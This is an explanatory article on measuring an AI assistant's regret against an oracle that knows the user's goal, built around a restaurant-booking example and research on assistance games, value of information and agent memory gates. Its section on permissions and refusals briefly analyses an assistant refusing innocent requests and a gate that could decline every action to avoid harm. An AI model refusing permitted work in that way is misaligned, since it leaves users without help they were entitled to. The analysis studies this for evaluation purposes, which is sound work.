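# Measuring an AI assistant against one that knows what the user wants

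## Comparing an assistant with one that knows the user's goal

An AI assistant acts on requests made in ordinary language, such as to answer a question, write code, book a table or pay a bill. The user knows what the result is for, but the assistant has only the request and whatever it can gather from the conversation, files or earlier chats. Requests often leave something out. For example, someone who asks for a table for two on Friday may need a step-free entrance and not think to mention it.

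Developers commonly judge assistants by a success rate, the share of tasks that end well, but this figure alone does not show why the other tasks failed. Suppose that 56 of every 100 restaurant bookings come out right. The assistant may be using the booking site badly and failing on requests that were perfectly clear, in which case a developer would repair the software. The restaurants may be full so often that no assistant could have done better, in which case the developer would leave the software alone. Or the assistant may use the site well, and the restaurants may have room, but it books the wrong thing because users leave out a detail it needed, in which case the developer would teach it to ask.

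To isolate the harm done by gaps in a user's request, one can compare the assistant with an imaginary one that knows from the outset what the user wants. The more the imaginary assistant would have outperformed the real one, the more harm the gaps did. Decision theorists call this difference in performance regret, a technical term that doesn't refer to the user's feelings.

### The terms, and a restaurant with two branches

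The user's *intent*, or goal, is what they want from the interaction, including requirements they did not state. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each assistant action in each situation. "Always book the nearer branch" is a policy, and so is "ask if two branches share a name, otherwise book"; a large language model amounts to a very complicated one. The *value* of a policy is the average benefit to the user under it, minus costs such as time spent answering questions. The average runs over users with different goals and over luck, since the same action does not always turn out the same way. An *oracle assistant* is a hypothetical assistant that knows the user's intent from the start. *Regret* is then a subtraction:

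regret = V(oracle) − V(assistant)

where V stands for value.

Suppose a user asks for a table at a restaurant with two branches and does not name the branch. They want branch A with probability 0.7 and branch B with probability 0.3. A correct booking is worth 1 to them, and any other outcome is worth 0. The assistant carries out a booking correctly 80% of the time, whichever branch it tries. It can also ask which branch the user means. Asking subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, for the user's time and patience, and the user always answers correctly.

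An assistant that never asks and always books A succeeds only when the user wants A and the booking goes through, so its value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An oracle assistant with the same skill at booking always picks the right branch but still fails on one booking in five, so its value is 0.80. The regret is 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24.

The average loss of 0.24 falls entirely on the 30% of users who want B. They get 0 from the assistant, whereas the oracle would have given them 0.8 on average. Users who want A lose nothing, because the oracle would have done the same thing as the assistant. Weighting each group's loss by its share of users gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

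An assistant that asks first chooses the right branch, but asking lowers its value from 0.80 to 0.70, a regret of 0.10. Its success rate is 80%, the same as the oracle's, so the loss appears only in the value.

Regret also distinguishes between the possible causes of the 56 per cent. It is zero where the request was clear but the assistant was clumsy, because telling the assistant the goal would not have helped. It is also zero where the restaurants were full. Only the assistant that did not know which branch the user wanted has positive regret, at 0.24. These values assume an oracle with the same skills as the assistant. If the oracle were more capable, clumsiness would add to regret too.

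### From hidden goals to assistance games

The formal version of this comparison comes from work on software helpers that predates assistants based on large language models. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, built it on the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice that specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward each action brings. Their version, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, has two actors, a user and an assistant, who take turns. The user's goal is drawn at random from a finite list when an episode begins and stays fixed until the end. The assistant observes the state of the world and everything the user does, but never the goal. It tries to maximize the expected total reward, counted from the user's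 point of view.

Their example, from an earlier paper (2007), is a doorman. A person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something and must open a door before each step. The assistant can open doors ahead of them. It does not know where the person is heading, but each step is evidence, and some destinations soon look unlikely. A more practical example is an assistant that offers shortcuts to folders while someone looks for the place to save a file.

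In this model, the oracle's task is easier because it knows the goal, which reduces the task to an ordinary Markov decision process. The task is much harder for an assistant that doesn't know the goal. Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether any policy can reach a given total reward is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Their proof relies on rather perverse cases, in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the knowledge.

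Fern and Tadepalli therefore also studied a version in which unhelpful offers do no harm. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers help, which the user accepts if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores. Users accept every offer from an oracle, so the assistant's regret is the number of its offers they turn down. This let the researchers prove an upper bound on regret that depends on how uncertain the goal is at the outset. Folder shortcuts fit this version because an unwanted shortcut leaves the user no worse off. The restaurant example doesn't fit, because a table at the wrong branch forfeits the whole benefit.

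In the longer journal article that followed, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues use the term "oracle assistant". They tested their assistants with human subjects in two game-like environments, and also on folder navigation, and found that the assistants substantially reduced the user's effort. They remarked that an assistant unsure of the goal is unlikely to perform as well as one that knows it. Some regret is therefore normal and doesn't prove that an assistant is defective. The restaurant example takes the 0.7 and 0.3 as given, but they pointed out that a developer will often lack good information about how common each goal is and how users behave. They proposed that the assistant estimate both as it goes.

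In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a related model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do.) *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) groups it with the hidden-goal model under the name "assistance games", in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Fern and Tadepalli took the user's behaviour as given, but in a game the user also has a policy and may act partly to inform the assistant. The value therefore depends on both the user's policy and the assistant's. For example, a user who has learned that an assistant guesses badly may write longer requests, which will raise the assistant's score even though the assistant hasn't improved.

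For years, most studies of these games used around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues created one in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Missing information hurts some kinds of help more than others. The assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the house, but it needs to know a good deal to add the final decorations.

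Laidlaw and colleagues' first attempt comes close to comparing an assistant with one that knows the user's goal. They used PPO, a common algorithm that learns by trial and error from rewards. An assistant trained this way built houses easily when it knew the plan, but contributed essentially none of the finished house when the plan was hidden. A simulated human needed 200 building actions alone and 203 with the assistant that couldn't see the plan. The researchers think the rewards were too noisy to learn from. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and earned a penalty, so it drifted towards building little or nothing.

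In AssistanceZero, the paper's own algorithm, a neural network predicts the human's next action and the reward that will follow, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan. With its help, the simulated human needed 158 actions instead of 200 and completed about 80% of the house instead of 71%. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they took.

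AssistanceZero's saving of 42 actions is a solid result, but it is measured against having no assistant at all. Regret is measured against an assistant that has the plan, so calculating it would require the number of actions the human takes with that assistant. If the human still took 150 actions, more information about the plan could improve AssistanceZero only slightly, but if the human took only 20, most of the possible help would still be missing.

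### Intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's product policy now addresses the gap between a user's request and their goal. On 29 October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions. The revised document rests on five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

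OpenAI still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person wants. Preferences that a model has inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revised Model Spec. The model must also distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred.

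*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes an example from the Spec that has nearly the same structure as the restaurant example. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now tells it to order a lava cake. Placing the order at once counts as a violation because it ignores the earlier request. Refusing outright is also a violation because it gives that request too much weight. The approved reply is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding, since the message does not settle which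 the user intends and asking takes little effort.

Under the Model Spec, faithfulness to intent remains subject to safety boundaries and human oversight, as Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) notes. A fair oracle for such a model has to respect the same limits, or every justified refusal would count as regret.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. We can learn how far they fall short only by measuring, and regret is the natural unit for the part of the shortfall that comes from not knowing the user's intent.

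### The two values a measurement needs

Any such measurement needs both V(assistant) and V(oracle). V(assistant) can be laborious to measure, since a user who ends up at the wrong branch may never report it. But the assistant exists and has dealt with real people, so someone can ask them how things turned out.

Nobody has ever run the oracle, so its results have to be inferred. Suppose 100 people use the assistant that always books A, and the outcomes match the probabilities exactly. The assistant makes 56 good bookings and fails 44 times. In 14 of the failures the user wanted A but the booking went wrong, and in the other 30 the user wanted B. The oracle would have failed the same 14 users and 6 of the 30, because it also gets one booking in five wrong. Knowing the goal would therefore have prevented 24 failures and left the other 20 unchanged. A record of only requests and failures doesn't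 distinguish these two groups, so one also has to find out which branch each user wanted. Even that isn't quite enough, because this assistant has never tried to book branch B, and its 80% success rate there is an assumption of the example. The oracle was the easy part of Fern and Tadepalli's model, because whoever writes down the model also writes down the goals. With real users, someone has to discover the goals first and then work out what the assistant would have done had it known them.

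## Choosing what the oracle knows and can do

The regret of 0.24 in the restaurant example depends on the choice of oracle. That oracle knew which branch the user wanted but, like the assistant, got one booking in five wrong. Against an oracle that never gets a booking wrong, the same assistant has a regret of 0.44. Against a comparator that doesn't know the branch either, but acts as well as possible without that knowledge, the regret is 0.14. Each figure is correct for its own comparator, so a reported regret is hard to interpret without knowing what the comparator knew and could do.

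### Three comparators and three kinds of loss

The strictest comparison is with a flawless assistant, which knows the branch and always books it successfully, giving it a value of 1.00. The oracle used so far is a less demanding comparison. It is the system being tested, but told the user's goal, and its value is 0.80. Developers can approximate this oracle with a *full-information run*, in which they give the system the same task with the complete request.

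One can also compare the assistant with the *best uninformed assistant*, which has the same booking skill and follows the best policy possible when it sees only the request and the user's replies. Asking first earns it 0.70, always booking A earns 0.56, and always booking B earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Choosing among these three at random only averages their scores, so its best policy is to ask first.

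The distance from the flawless assistant to the one that always books A now breaks into three parts:

1.00 − 0.56 = (1.00 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.56)

0.44 = 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.14

The 0.20 is *execution loss*, which better booking software would reduce but knowing the user's goal would not. The 0.10 is *unavoidable loss*, because even the best assistant that doesn't know the goal would incur it, here by taking up the user's time. The 0.14 is *avoidable loss*, because the assistant could have asked and didn't. The regret of 0.24 is the sum of the unavoidable and avoidable losses.

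The sum works for any four numbers because the middle values cancel, but the labels make sense only if no part is negative. In theory, none can be, because nothing beats a flawless assistant, a system that knows the goal can ignore it and act as an uninformed one would, and no uninformed policy beats the best one. But a real system might not use its extra information well. A language model that handles a short request well may do worse on a longer, complete one, and a full-information run would then understate the regret.

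*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the split between unavoidable and avoidable loss. It studies agents that act in an environment they don't fully know, and defines regret relative to an oracle with a stated set of information. One such oracle knows the environment exactly. A second knows only how likely each environment is, and plans perfectly given that knowledge. An agent's regret against the first oracle equals its regret against the second plus the second's regret against the first. In the restaurant example, that is 0.24 = 0.14 + 0.10.

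Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, reach the same split for physical systems, where a few observed positions may not reveal, for example, which way an object is facing. They also show that the unavoidable part is zero exactly when a single action is best whatever the hidden facts are. If a restaurant's two branches keep the same opening hours, a user who asks when it opens loses nothing by not naming a branch. Counting ambiguous requests is therefore a poor way to estimate regret.

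For a choice between two actions, Meng and colleagues give an exact formula. Let δ be the difference in cost between the actions, which depends on the hidden facts. The unavoidable loss is then

½ × (average of |δ| − |average of δ|)

Suppose the assistant can only book A or book B. The right branch beats the wrong one by 0.8 in either case, so the average of |δ| is 0.8. The average of δ itself is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32. Half the difference between these averages is 0.24, which is the assistant's whole regret, so all of it is unavoidable if the assistant cannot ask. Once it can ask, 0.14 of that regret becomes avoidable, even if it keeps booking as before. Anyone who calls a loss avoidable therefore has to say what else the assistant could have done, such as asking or looking up which branch the user chose last time.

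Some analyses assume there is no execution loss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers planners that guess a goal and then carry out a perfect plan for it. Their regret is zero whenever the guess is right. Their average regret is at least the probability of a wrong guess times the smallest loss from confusing two goals, and at most that probability times the largest such loss. In the restaurant example, the probability of a wrong guess is 0.3 and every confusion loses 0.8, so the average regret is exactly 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. But the assistant that asks never picks the wrong branch and still has a regret of 0.10, so counting wrong guesses isn't enough when asking a question also lowers the payoff.

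An oracle can also know too much. Suppose the assistant had one attempt at each booking, by phone or online, and each method independently worked 80% of the time. An oracle that could foresee the outcome would pick whichever method was going to work. It would fail only when both methods were going to fail, so it would succeed 96% of the time. The best possible assistant that knew the branch would still succeed only 80% of the time, so it would appear to lose 0.16 entirely because of luck. For this reason, *Adaptive Policy-Guided Error Mitigation (APGEM)* (2026), a paper on reducing noise in quantum machine learning, avoids such an oracle and compares its policy with the choice that has the best expected result.

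### What it is worth to know the goal

Decision theory has an older name for the loss from not knowing, the *expected value of perfect information*. It is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average result of the best choice made beforehand. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Covariance*, points out that this is the regret of someone who has to commit to a single decision in advance and picks the best one. An assistant that cannot ask does best by booking A, so the value of perfect information to it is again 0.24.

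Information has value only if it changes the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example from public health. A government will adopt a clean-air policy only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is about 375, so it rejects the policy. Learning that the true number is 200 would have no value, because the government would still reject it. Learning that the number is 600 would reverse the decision, for a gain of 100 strokes prevented beyond the threshold. Likewise, if an assistant would otherwise always book A, learning the branch helps only when the user wants B.

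An assistant that can ask for this information loses 0.10 by asking, so it would have saved only 0.10 if the user had named the branch in the request. The unavoidable loss from not knowing is therefore 0.10, not 0.24. This is the value of perfect information to an assistant that already makes the best use of its questions. The information is worth 0.24, so asking for it brings a net gain of 0.14, which equals the avoidable loss of the assistant that never asks. Jackson and colleagues make the same subtraction when they judge whether a proposed study is worth its cost.

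The split therefore depends heavily on how much weight the evaluator gives the user's time. The assistant in this table always books A, and its regret is 0.24 in every row.

| Price of a question | Best uninformed policy | Unavoidable cost | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | Ask | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | Ask | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | Book A | 0.24 | 0 |

If questions are free, always booking A is careless. If they cost 0.30, it is the best policy there is.

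A penalty of 0.10 for asking a question would be reasonable if a correct booking saved the user a five-minute phone call and the question took thirty seconds to answer. It would be too low if the user had put the phone away and the last table was taken before they replied. Health economists face a similar problem when they weigh money against health. Jackson and colleagues cite the British agency NICE, which uses around £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. Someone evaluating an assistant also has to choose a penalty, and can report results at several values to show how much they depend on that choice.

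These calculations also assume that only averages matter. For people who care about risk too, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from the most a person should pay for it. It advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across problems when attitudes to risk matter.

### Hidden truth and available evidence

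The difference between an oracle that knows the truth and a planner that knows only the evidence matters in tests of current AI agents. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act on facts they stored in earlier sessions. For example, if the user supplied a delivery address sixty days ago, an agent can use it without checking to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The researchers built a gate between the agent's plan and its execution. For each proposed action, the gate can let the agent go ahead, check some of the remembered facts, or decline.

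To test the gate, the researchers let an agent collect memories in a simulated environment. Then, without telling the agent, they changed a fact that mattered, an irrelevant fact, or nothing. They used two oracles. The first saw the changed environment and so knew which memories were out of date. The researchers used it to audit the test cases and to score whether the system identified the right facts to worry about. To grade decisions, they instead used an exact planner that had only the gate's own information: its estimates of which facts mattered and how likely each was to be wrong, plus the cost and reliability of every check.

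Their reason is that, before the first check, a case where nothing has changed looks identical to one where a crucial fact has, so any policy that relies on the available information must treat them alike. Regret against the hidden truth would therefore count irreducible uncertainty as well as bad decisions. The same problem arises in the restaurant example when two users type the same words but want different branches.

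In 2,000 controlled cases, Wang and colleagues measured total loss as the loss from bad decisions plus the loss from checking. A policy that fixed its checks in advance lost 0.0746 more than the exact planner, and one that chose each check after seeing the result of the last lost 0.0431 more. Both differences are avoidable losses, because the planner faces the same uncertainty. A policy of checking everything let through the fewest harmful actions (0.55%, against 1.70% for the planner), but checking added so much loss that its total was more than twice the planner's. Someone who gave more weight to harm might prefer checking everything.

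A gate can have zero regret against such a planner and still fail tasks. On the main benchmark, the gate matched the planner on every reported measure, but about a quarter of the tasks failed. The planner also works from the gate's beliefs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that solving the problem exactly doesn't show that those beliefs are right or that the gate accounts for every relevant fact.

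In the restaurant example, suppose the assistant wrongly believes that 95% of users want A. A planner with the same belief would value booking A at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and asking at only 0.70, so it would book A too. The assistant would then have no regret against the planner, even though asking would have scored 0.14 more on average. The loss shows up only if the planner uses the true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest comparing the assistant with such a planner to measure the harm from mistaken beliefs about how common each possibility is.

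### An oracle whose proposals users can reject

An assistant that knows what the user wants can still fail if the user has to approve each step. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) simulated an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program or a design, and a user who accepts or rejects them. The simulated users prefer valuable changes but find large ones hard to evaluate, so they may reject a large change they would have liked and accept a smaller one instead. The assistant has to learn both what the user wants and how much large changes put them off.

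Their *depth-2 oracle* knows both from the start, as well as how consistently the user responds. It plans two proposals ahead, as the researchers' method does, and users can still reject its proposals. In the main task, the assistant had five proposals to bring the user to the end of one of four branches. The oracle succeeded in 99.0% of 200 runs and the researchers' method in 51.5%. In a smaller task with only two proposals, the figures were 99.5% and 81.5%. In that task, the researchers' method always used its first proposal to find out what the user wanted, which the oracle never needed to do.

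The oracle and the method differ only in what they know about the user, so the gap of 47.5 percentage points in the main task measures how much that particular planner loses by knowing less. A different planner with the same knowledge might lose less. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that, when looking ahead, ignores what the user's next response might teach it. It started with no more knowledge of the user than the main method but succeeded 76.5% of the time. At least 25 of the 47.5 points were therefore avoidable, and at most 22.5 were unavoidable for an assistant of this kind. The estimates have standard errors of up to about 3.5 points, but the avoidable share is clearly large.

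The depth-2 oracle knows the user's tolerance for large changes as well as their goal. An assistant that knew only the goal might propose going straight there, and the user might refuse because they couldn't evaluate so large a change. Part of the gap between the assistant and the oracle therefore comes from not knowing this tolerance. Separating that part from ignorance of the goal would require another oracle that knew the goal but had to learn the rest. The depth-2 oracle also looks only two proposals ahead and takes the user's behaviour as given. An even stronger comparator would be the best joint policy for the human and the assistant.

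### Permissions and refusals

Regret can change noticeably if the oracle doesn't share the assistant's permissions and refusal rules. Suppose 10 of every 100 users ask the restaurant assistant to charge the deposit to a colleague's card without the colleague's consent, and the assistant refuses. An oracle without this refusal rule would complete eight of those bookings and add 0.08 to the average regret, while an oracle with the rule would add nothing.

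Rules can also change how much an assistant loses by not knowing what the user wants. If every assistant must get the user's approval before paying a deposit, the oracle has to interrupt the user too, and its value falls from 0.80 to 0.70. An assistant that asks for the branch and the approval in one message then has no regret.

Wang and colleagues apply this principle to their exact planner. It can allow an action only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm stay within the gate's limits, and it incurs the same penalty as the gate for declining. The penalty matters because a gate could avoid both harm and checking by declining every action. The researchers therefore also report how often the gate allows an action.

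Refusals are harder to score when they depend on what the user intends. Suppose the user doesn't mention that the card belongs to a colleague. The assistant makes the booking, which is worth 0.8 to the user on average, while the oracle knows whose card it is and refuses. The regret is −0.8, as if knowing less had made the assistant more helpful. This happens because value includes the user's benefit but not the colleague's loss. An evaluator can include harm to others in the value or report such requests separately.

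The opposite case is an assistant that refuses an innocent request because it cannot rule out a bad purpose. The oracle knows the purpose is innocent, so it helps, and the assistant has regret even though its refusal may have been justified. Whether that regret was avoidable depends on what the best uninformed assistant would have done under the same rules. If a question could easily have settled the matter, the assistant should have asked it. If the user's answer would have been no more trustworthy than the request, the regret is an unavoidable result of the rule.

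### Averages, worst cases and ratios

So far regret has been an average over users. *Worst-case regret* is instead the loss for the goal that the assistant serves least well. For the assistant that always books A, this is the 0.8 lost by users who want B. An assistant that asks has a regret of 0.10 whatever the goal, so it does better on both measures. If asking caused a loss of 0.30 instead, always booking A would have the lower average regret, 0.24 against 0.30, but asking would still have the lower worst-case regret, 0.30 against 0.8. Worst-case regret can also be calculated without knowing how common each goal is.

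Kleine Buening and colleagues explain that choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value can give absurd results, because the worst case may be one in which no policy earns anything. If the restaurant could be full, for example, every assistant would have a worst-case value of zero, but a full restaurant adds nothing to any assistant's regret.

They also prove that, when the number of possible environments is finite, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee equals the average regret of the best uninformed policy under the least favourable mix of those environments. In the restaurant example, where asking a question loses 0.10, both are 0.10. Even if users were evenly split between the branches, the best uninformed assistant would ask and lose no more than 0.10.

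Regret subtracts the assistant's value from the oracle's, but one can also divide the assistant's value by the oracle's. The assistant that always books A achieves 0.56 / 0.80, or 70% of the oracle's value. If the restaurant were full half the time, both values would halve, so the regret would fall from 0.24 to 0.12 but the ratio would stay at 70%. Regret shows how much benefit users lose, and the ratio makes it easier to compare tasks on which the oracle achieves different values. RegretBench, a benchmark for whole dialogues, uses a normalised regret.

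Ratios depend on where the scale starts. If an evaluator added 0.5 to the value of every outcome, the regret would still be 0.24, but the ratio would rise from 70% to about 82% even though no one's experience had changed. Averaging ratios across tasks also gives too much weight to tasks on which little was possible. An assistant that achieves 0.01 where the oracle achieves 0.02 scores 50%, the same as one that achieves 0.40 where the oracle achieves 0.80. Dividing the total regret by the oracle's total value avoids this problem.

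## How large the loss must be when the goal is hidden

The restaurant example has only two goals and three sensible policies, so its regret is easy to calculate by hand. A real assistant faces far too many goals and policies for that. Theorists have instead proved upper bounds on a sensible assistant's regret and lower bounds that apply to every assistant. Each bound depends on assumptions about users, some of which fit conversation badly.

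### Counting rejected suggestions

The simplest upper bound on regret comes from the helper-action model, a version of Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model. In this version, unwanted suggestions do no harm, and regret is the number of suggestions the user rejects. After each rejection, the user takes their own step towards the goal.

A simple rule keeps the number of rejections low. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far, and weights each by how common it was at the start. It then suggests the action that suits the goals with the largest combined weight.

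Suppose the user rejects a suggestion and does something else. If the suggestion suited goals with at least half of the remaining weight, the assistant can rule out all of those goals, because a user with any of them would have accepted. If it suited goals with less than half, so must the action the user took instead, because otherwise the assistant would have suggested that action. The user's action must suit their goal, so the assistant can rule out every goal it doesn't suit. Either way, at most half the weight remains.

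After n rejections, then, at most 1/2ⁿ of the original weight is left. The true goal never leaves the list, so its probability p cannot exceed 1/2ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/p). Averaging over all goals gives

expected regret ≤ sum over all goals of p × log₂(1/p)

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the goals, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3 bits. The first rejection leaves at most four goals, the second at most two and the third only one, after which the assistant makes no more mistakes. The limit on rejections grows slowly with the number of goals. Even a million equally likely goals allow fewer than 20. For a given number of goals, the limit is lower when some are more likely than others. If 65% of users share one of the eight goals and each of the others accounts for 5%, the entropy is about 1.9 bits, and users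 with the common goal never have to reject anything.

The restaurant example fits this model if the assistant only drafts a booking, which the user can dismiss without losing anything. A 0.7 to 0.3 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the ceiling is 0.88 rejections per user. The assistant drafts a booking for A and 30% of users dismiss it, so the actual average is 0.3 rejections per user, about a third of the ceiling.

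Fern and colleagues also constructed a case in which no assistant does well. With eight goals, it can be pictured as a building where the user takes three left or right turns to reach one of eight equally likely rooms. At each fork the assistant has an even chance of opening the wrong door, whatever its policy, so it averages 1.5 rejections. In general, any assistant in this layout has an expected regret of half the logarithm of the number of goals. The upper bound for the same building is the full logarithm, and the researchers left the gap as an open problem.

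The layout matters as much as the number of goals. Suppose that seven of the eight rooms open off a corridor and the last is at its end. The assistant can always open the next door, and the user will reject this help at most once, when they enter their own room. Fern and colleagues proved that when the user has only one acceptable action at each step and nothing happens by chance, a quick calculation on the tree of possible routes gives the lowest worst-case regret. This is 3 for the branching building and 1 for the corridor.

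So far the assistant has known how common each goal is. If it uses mistaken probabilities q in place of the true p, the same proof gives a ceiling of

entropy + sum over all goals of p × log₂(p/q)

The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when q matches p and grows as they differ. If eight goals are equally common but the assistant assumes that one accounts for 93% of users and the others for 1% each, the ceiling rises from 3 to about 5.8. An assistant that doesn't know how common the goals are can treat them as equally likely, and the number of rejections by any user will then be at most log₂ of the number of goals. Vague beliefs are therefore fairly safe compared with confident mistakes. If the assistant gives the true goal zero probability, the KL term is infinite and there is no guarantee.

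The simple rule is good but not always optimal, and finding the best policy remains hard. Even when wrong suggestions are harmless, the problem is PSPACE-complete in general, because chance events in the environment can make it as difficult as an unpredictable user would. The simple rule is optimal if each goal leaves the user only one acceptable action at a time. But if the user can choose between a few equally good actions, as someone crossing a grid often can, minimising the worst-case regret is NP-complete even when nothing is random. An evaluator may therefore be unable to calculate exactly how much regret the best uninformed assistant would have. Where the model applies, though, entropy gives an upper bound on this unavoidable regret that takes almost no computation.

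### Goals that the evidence cannot separate

The halving argument assumes that every rejection is certain evidence about the goal, but in most settings the evidence is noisy. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the University of Oxford, is about people who control a robot through brain signals. The person imagines a movement that stands for one of several targets, and a decoder guesses the target from the signals, often wrongly. A planner combines the guesses so far and steers the robot towards the target that looks most likely. Every step towards the wrong target adds to the regret.

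A *confusion matrix* describes the decoder's errors. Each row gives the probability of every possible guess when the person has a particular goal. If two rows differ even slightly, enough guesses will reveal which of the two goals the person has, but if the rows are identical, the guesses contain no information about which it is.

The paper proves that total regret stays below a fixed ceiling, however long the task lasts, if every pair of rows differs, but grows in proportion to time if any two rows are identical.

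For example, suppose there are two goals and the decoder guesses correctly 80% of the time for either one. The chance that the planner still favours the wrong goal after t guesses is then at most (2√(0.8 × 0.2))ᵗ, which is 0.8ᵗ. Summed over all steps, 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … equals 4, so on average the planner favours the wrong goal for at most four steps, however long the task lasts. If the decoder is right 60% of the time, the bound is about 48 steps. At 50%, the guesses are distributed the same way under both goals, so every term is 1 and the sum grows without limit.

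For more than two goals, the paper adds up a similar series for every pair. The *Chernoff information* Γᵢⱼ measures how quickly guesses separate goals i and j, in the sense that the chance of mistaking one for the other after t guesses is at most e^(−Γᵢⱼt). If a guess arrives at every step, e^(−Γᵢⱼ) is the smallest value that the following sum takes as s varies between 0 and 1:

sum over all guesses m of Cᵢₘ^(1−s) × Cⱼₘ^s

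Here Cᵢₘ is the probability of guess m when the goal is i. With K equally likely goals, the predictor of regret is

U = (1/K) × sum over all i and all j ≠ i of 1/(e^Γᵢⱼ − 1)

U is an upper bound on the average number of steps spent pursuing a wrong goal. Multiplying it by the largest loss from one such step gives an upper bound on regret.

The pairs that are hardest to separate dominate this sum, so a decoder's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, and the decoder always recognises eight of them but cannot distinguish the other two. Its accuracy is 90%, yet on average the planner will be wrong on a tenth of steps, however long the task lasts. A decoder with 50% accuracy whose ten rows are all different will do worse at first but eventually settle on the right goal.

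The researchers illustrate this with two decoders for one person's brain recordings. On held-out validation data, each decoder got 20 of 57 trials right (35.1%), but U was 99.4 for one and 170.5 for the other. They then used each decoder's errors on a separate set of recordings to drive a simulated reaching task. The regrets were 11.3 and 108.8, a 9.6-fold difference in the direction U had predicted.

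Ordinary accuracy may explain part of the difference in that comparison, since the decoders' accuracies on the separate recordings were 48.3% and 34.7%. The paper presents the pair only as an illustration because the validation data had about 14 trials for each movement. Its synthetic experiment is more convincing. It used five confusion matrices, all with an accuracy of 50%, in which one pair of goals became progressively harder to tell apart. Regret rose from 22.7 to 162.6, about sevenfold.

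The predictor is most useful for comparing decoders that draw on different kinds of information. Among such decoders with similar accuracy, it correctly identified the one with the higher regret in about 77% of pairs, compared with only 56% when the decoders all used the same features of the brain signal. It is better at ranking decoders than at estimating their regret. In the dataset that contained the illustrative pair, the typical regret was 13% of the ceiling.

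For an assistant that reads requests, users who type the same words but want different branches correspond to two identical rows. Rereading the request can't distinguish them, so the assistant needs other evidence, such as the answer to a question. The theorem doesn't cover questions, because it assumes that the evidence doesn't depend on what the assistant does. It also assumes that successive signals are independent once the goal is fixed. A user who calls branch B by branch A's name will probably repeat the mistake, so a second message may reveal much less than an independent one would.

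### Letting the user adapt

In both of these models, the user's behaviour is a given. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the user and the assistant learn together. In each of T rounds, the user has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

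The Berkeley researchers measure *assistance regret*, which is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the user and assistant actually earned. One policy sets the user's action for each preference, and the other sets the assistant's response to each user action. Even in this best pair, the assistant cannot see the user's preference, but the user signals it as helpfully as possible.

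Assistance regret can therefore be zero when regret against an oracle is not. Suppose a restaurant has three branches, which 50%, 30% and 20% of users want, but the booking form has only two buttons. The best pair of policies for the user and assistant assigns the buttons to the two most popular branches. If bookings never fail, this pair succeeds 80% of the time, and an oracle would succeed every time. A user and assistant who follow these policies have no assistance regret, but they lose 0.2 per booking compared with the oracle.

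In the original example, users could name the branch in the request. If that took no effort, the best user-assistant pair would do it and earn 0.80. A pair in which the user never names the branch and the assistant always books A would lose 0.24 per round. Assistance regret assigns this loss to the pair as a whole and doesn't divide it between the user who left out the branch and the assistant that didn't ask.

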